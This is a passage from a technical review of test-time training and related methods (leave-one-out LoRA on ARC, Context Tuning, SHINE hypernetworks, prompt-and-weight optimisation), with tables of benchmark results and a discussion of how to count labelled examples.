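1. Leave out one pair. Put A and B in a prompt as examples, and make C the question. Doing this for each pair gives three practice problems with known answers.
2. Change the order of the examples, which makes six.
3. Transform whole practice problems, for instance by rotating every grid or swapping two colours throughout. Keep up to 250 problems.
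4. Train a LoRA on them for two epochs.
5. Put A, B and C in the prompt, and answer the real question with the LoRA in place.
6. Discard the LoRA before the next puzzle.

The main part of the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yⱼ | every pair except j, xⱼ)

summed over the practice problems. Akyürek and colleagues also count the model's predictions for the examples inside each prompt, except the first, which nobody could predict without having seen the rule.

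Transformations suit this format. If blocks fall to the bottom, rotating the grids makes them fall to one side. The other rotated pairs in the prompt show the new direction, so the practice problem still makes sense. Training a model on single rotated pairs would give it contradictory examples of which way blocks fall.

### Results on ARC and Big-Bench Hard

For most of their ARC experiments, Akyürek and colleagues used 80 puzzles and a Llama 3.2 1B model they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. For Big-Bench Hard, they used Llama 3.1 8B with ten examples per task and no transformations, because the tasks have no common format to transform. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time.

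| Version | ARC puzzles solved, out of 80 | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 5 | 50.5% |
| Test-time training | 29 | 57.8% |
| Training on single pairs | 18 | 51.5% |
| No transformations | 13 | – |
| No reordering | – | 55.7% |
| Loss on the final answer only | 26 | 54.4% |
| One LoRA for all tasks | 22 | above 57.8% |

On Big-Bench Hard, training on single pairs scored only one point higher than prompting, so nearly all the gain came from training with examples in the prompt. On ARC, transformations mattered even more than the leave-one-out format. The difference between 29 and 26 puzzles could easily be due to chance. Akyürek and colleagues also chose the learning rate and number of epochs on these 80 puzzles, so the 29 is probably a little high.

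Sharing one LoRA across tasks hurt performance on ARC, where all the puzzles look alike but have different rules. It improved performance on Big-Bench Hard, where each task has its own written instructions and some tasks are closely related.

Gains on Big-Bench Hard varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose by at least five points on nine of the 27 tasks and by less than two, or not at all, on 15. The largest gains, of 20 to 50 points, were on tasks such as closing brackets in the right order. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on the task of evaluating true-or-false expressions, which was probably harder because the model had to answer without showing its working.

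"Test-time" describes these results only loosely. Most tasks had 240 test questions and used one update for all of them, so the method was much the same as Bornschein and colleagues' hybrid with ten examples.

On all 400 ARC evaluation puzzles, test-time training raised the score of an 8B Llama model from 18.3% to 47.1%. Some of that gain may have come from voting, because the system answered several transformed versions of each puzzle, reversed the transformations, and submitted the two most common answers. With another group's fine-tuned model and a second system that writes programs, the score was about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%.

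### ARC since 2024

The ARC Prize, a yearly competition, has since moved on to harder puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner scored 91.25% on a hidden set, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that four teams passed 85%.

Some of the best systems now learn from a puzzle's examples without training on them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by having AI agents write programs for each puzzle, test them and revise the results. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, its agents kept files of confirmed and rejected rules, and the system scored 75.56% with no training on the test games. A program is easy to check against three examples, so this approach can learn a lot from very few labels when somebody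 can write the rule down. Rules for a bank's 77 categories would be much harder to write.

Test-time training on ARC also works without a language model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and the solved pairs of the test puzzles. It scored 44% on the original ARC, close to the 8B Llama model's 47.1%, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of Llama's score may therefore have come from training on puzzles, and very little from what it had learned from text.

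### Training the stored examples

The numbers that a server caches for each token of a prompt are called keys and values. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, use them as the starting point for training:

1. Run the model over the labelled examples once, and store the keys and values.
2. Pick one example. Hide its own stored numbers, so that the model can't copy the answer, and randomly drop a few of the others.
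3. Have the model predict the example's answer from what remains, and adjust the stored numbers by gradient descent. The weights stay as they are.
4. Repeat for the other examples, usually for 16 to 200 steps. Then use the adjusted numbers in place of the prompt.

Prefix-tuning trains as many parameters as Context Tuning, and in the same place, but starts from tokens unrelated to the task. The table compares the methods on 26 small language tasks (GPT-2), exam questions from MMLU (Llama 3.2 3B), Big-Bench Hard (Llama 3 8B) and ARC (Llama 3.2 1B). The first two have 16 examples per task, Big-Bench Hard has ten, and ARC usually has two to four. The times are for training on one task.

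| Method | Language tasks | MMLU | Big-Bench Hard | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 35.6% | 41.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% |
| LoRA | 42.8% (156 s) | 40.1% (16 s) | 51.7% (9 s) | 13.5% (14 s) |
| Prefix-tuning | 41.1% (144 s) | 38.8% (8 s) | 52.8% (9 s) | 20.5% (24 s) |
| Test-time training | 44.1% (342 s) | 43.6% (30 s) | 57.8% (14 s) | 23.8% (56 s) |
| Context Tuning | 44.2% (145 s) | 43.7% (9 s) | 57.9% (7 s) | 23.8% (26 s) |

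Context Tuning matched test-time training in half the time or less. It is faster because each step processes a single example, which attends to the stored numbers, while test-time training reprocesses the whole prompt. The ARC runs used no transformations or voting, so the rise from 13.3% to 23.8% is better evidence that the update itself helps than the larger gain Akyürek and colleagues reported.

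Starting from the examples doesn't fully explain Context Tuning's lead over prefix-tuning. Without the hiding and dropping in step 2, Context Tuning scored 51.4% on Big-Bench Hard, slightly below prefix-tuning. The LoRA baseline may also be weak on the language tasks. In the *MetaICL* experiments on the same collection, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large on 16 examples scored 46.4, more than any single method in the table.

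The most useful result on plateaus comes from a smaller test with more examples, covering the eight Big-Bench Hard tasks for which 100 examples fit in Llama 3 8B's context window.

| Method | 25 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 48.7% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| Context Tuning, 3 epochs | 50.5% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Context Tuning, 40 epochs | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.6% |

All three rows use the same frozen weights. Prompting got slightly worse with more examples, but the examples still held information that the network could use once training had adjusted the stored numbers. So on these tasks, the plateau came from how the model represented the examples after reading them once. Better-chosen text might not fix this, because training can give the stored numbers values that no text would produce.

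Context Tuning also levelled off when trained for only three epochs, but longer training removed the plateau. Lu, Teehan and colleagues did not run LoRA or test-time training at these sizes, so their results don't show whether updating the weights would have done even better.

### Theory for non-linear functions

Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, prove that test-time training can keep improving with more examples in a simplified setting. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the output is

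y = σ(β · x) + noise

The direction β determines which combination of the inputs matters, and the polynomial σ turns that combination into an output. Both change from task to task, but β always lies in the same r-dimensional subspace of the input space. A one-layer transformer learns this subspace during pretraining. At test time, the method finds β with a rank-1 LoRA and then refits the output layer to match σ.

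With high probability, the average error then exceeds the unavoidable noise by at most about

√(r^1.5 / N₃) + √(1 / N₄) + √(1 / m)

leaving out constants and logarithms. N₃ is the number of examples that refine the direction, N₄ the number that fit the polynomial, and m the width of the network. All three terms can become as small as one likes. The total number of inputs d doesn't appear, because pretraining has already narrowed the search to r dimensions.

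This guarantee does not apply to prompts with only three or ten examples. A first rough estimate of β takes at least about r³ examples, or r⁴ if σ is symmetric about zero. With r = 8, that is 512 or 4,096 examples, ignoring constant factors.

The method in the proof also leaves the examples out of the prompt when making its final prediction. Kuwataka and Suzuki explain that keeping them in helps when data is scarce, but leaves a bias in this kind of network that remains however many examples there are. The theorem therefore covers a method closer to ordinary fine-tuning from a well-prepared starting point than to the one Akyürek and colleagues used on ARC.

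Their experiment with a two-layer GPT-2 model only partly supports the contrast with prompting. When the test polynomials came from the same distribution as in pretraining, the model adapted to them so well through prompting that test-time training added almost nothing. When the distribution changed, test-time training did much better than prompting and kept improving with more examples. This agrees with the view that prompting falls short mainly on tasks unlike those in pretraining.

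An earlier paper, *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025), analyzes linear functions, where most of the gain came from the first gradient step. Test-time training also let TabPFN, the model for tabular data, work with fewer rows in its context. This reduces k but not necessarily n, because the update also needs labelled rows.

### Turning a text into weights in one pass

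*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, to turn a text into a LoRA for Qwen3-8B without any gradient steps at test time. Qwen processes the text followed by 148 special memory tokens, and a small transformer converts Qwen's activations for those tokens into the LoRA matrices A and B. The hypernetwork first trained on six billion tokens to produce LoRAs that let Qwen reproduce or complete a text no longer in its context, and then trained on questions and answers about texts.

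In the main test, Qwen answered 15 questions about each document. F1 measures the overlap with the correct answers.

| Method | F1 | Preparation | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 23.2 | none | 11.0 s |
| Document in the prompt | 69.4 | none | 14.2 s |
| LoRA fine-tuned on the document's questions | 33.0 | 29.3 s | 11.0 s |
| SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 s | 11.0 s |

SHINE reduces computation at inference because the document no longer takes up space in the prompt. It also produces a LoRA about a hundred times faster than fine-tuning does. But it scored almost 14 points lower than prompting, and the gap grows as the text gets longer. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, SHINE scored 63.6 and prompting 86.8. When other passages were added to bring the text to about 2,000 tokens, SHINE scored 37.5 and prompting 84.9.

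There is no evidence yet that adapting a model with a hypernetwork saves labelled examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their method on documents, not lists of inputs and labels, and did not plot a learning curve. Their standard version accepts up to 1,150 tokens, which fits about 42 Banking77 messages, fewer than one for each of the 77 labels. A hypernetwork trained on many lists of labelled examples might learn to adapt a model from very few of them, much as *MetaICL* does by prompting, but training the hypernetwork would use a great many labels from other tasks.

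### Changing the prompt and the weights in turn

A developer can optimise both a system's prompts and its model's weights. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced BetterTogether, which alternates between the two in systems that call a language model several times per question. It fine-tunes the model on its own intermediate steps from attempts that reached the right answer, so people only have to label final answers. Doing both worked much better than fine-tuning alone but only slightly better than prompt optimisation alone.

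Tiwari and colleagues, who alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning, ranked the single methods in the opposite order, perhaps because they trained the weights for longer. Both studies support combining the methods. However, Tiwari and colleagues report savings in training steps, and a method can take a third of the steps while using the same labelled problems.

Test-time training and Context Tuning can also be combined. Lu, Teehan and colleagues first trained a LoRA and then adjusted the stored examples. Accuracy rose from 44.1% with test-time training alone to 47.6% with both methods on the language tasks, and from 23.8% to 25.8% on ARC. It rose by half a point or less on MMLU and Big-Bench Hard, so the two methods probably fix much the same problem on those benchmarks.

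### Counting examples that nobody labelled

A puzzle with three solved pairs has n = 3, even if the model trains on 250 practice problems made from them. This correctly counts the puzzle's labels, but the result also depends on other things.

Akyürek and colleagues first trained their models on artificial puzzles. Some came from hand-written programs that generate new examples of the 400 ARC training puzzles, and others from 6,426 programs written by GPT-4 models. These puzzles don't count towards n, just as the labelled tasks used to train T0 didn't count in the T-Few comparison. The GPT-4 puzzles seem to have been unnecessary, since leaving them out improved the score after test-time training.

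The extra practice also takes compute. Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 ARC puzzles on one A100 GPU, or about seven minutes per puzzle. Long prompts need much more compute. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that one full update on a context of T tokens takes as much compute as generating about 1.2 × T tokens. For a prompt of 1,000 bank messages, about 25,000 tokens, a single step would take as much compute as generating 30,000 tokens. A bank could do this once, but repeating it for every message would take too much compute.

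Bansal and colleagues propose an update that needs less compute because it keeps the cached keys and values and trains only the query weights, which help determine how much each token attends to others. It raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on two collections of long-document tasks. The method needs no labels because it trains the model to predict stretches of the document, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it on long lists of labelled examples.

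Every way of making extra examples also assumes something about the task. Leaving out one example at a time and reordering the rest assumes only that the order carries no information, which is safe for most sets of bank messages. Rotations and colour swaps rely on knowing what kinds of rules ARC puzzles use, and bank messages have no equivalent. The closest substitute is paraphrasing the messages with a model, but an inaccurate paraphrase can change the label, for instance by obscuring whether a card is still lost or has been found.

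An experimenter could measure how many labelled pairs such assumptions replace. The programs that generate ARC training puzzles can produce as many new pairs as needed for the same rule, so the experimenter could plot accuracy against the number of real pairs, with and without transformations. The horizontal gap between the two curves would be the number of labelled pairs replaced.
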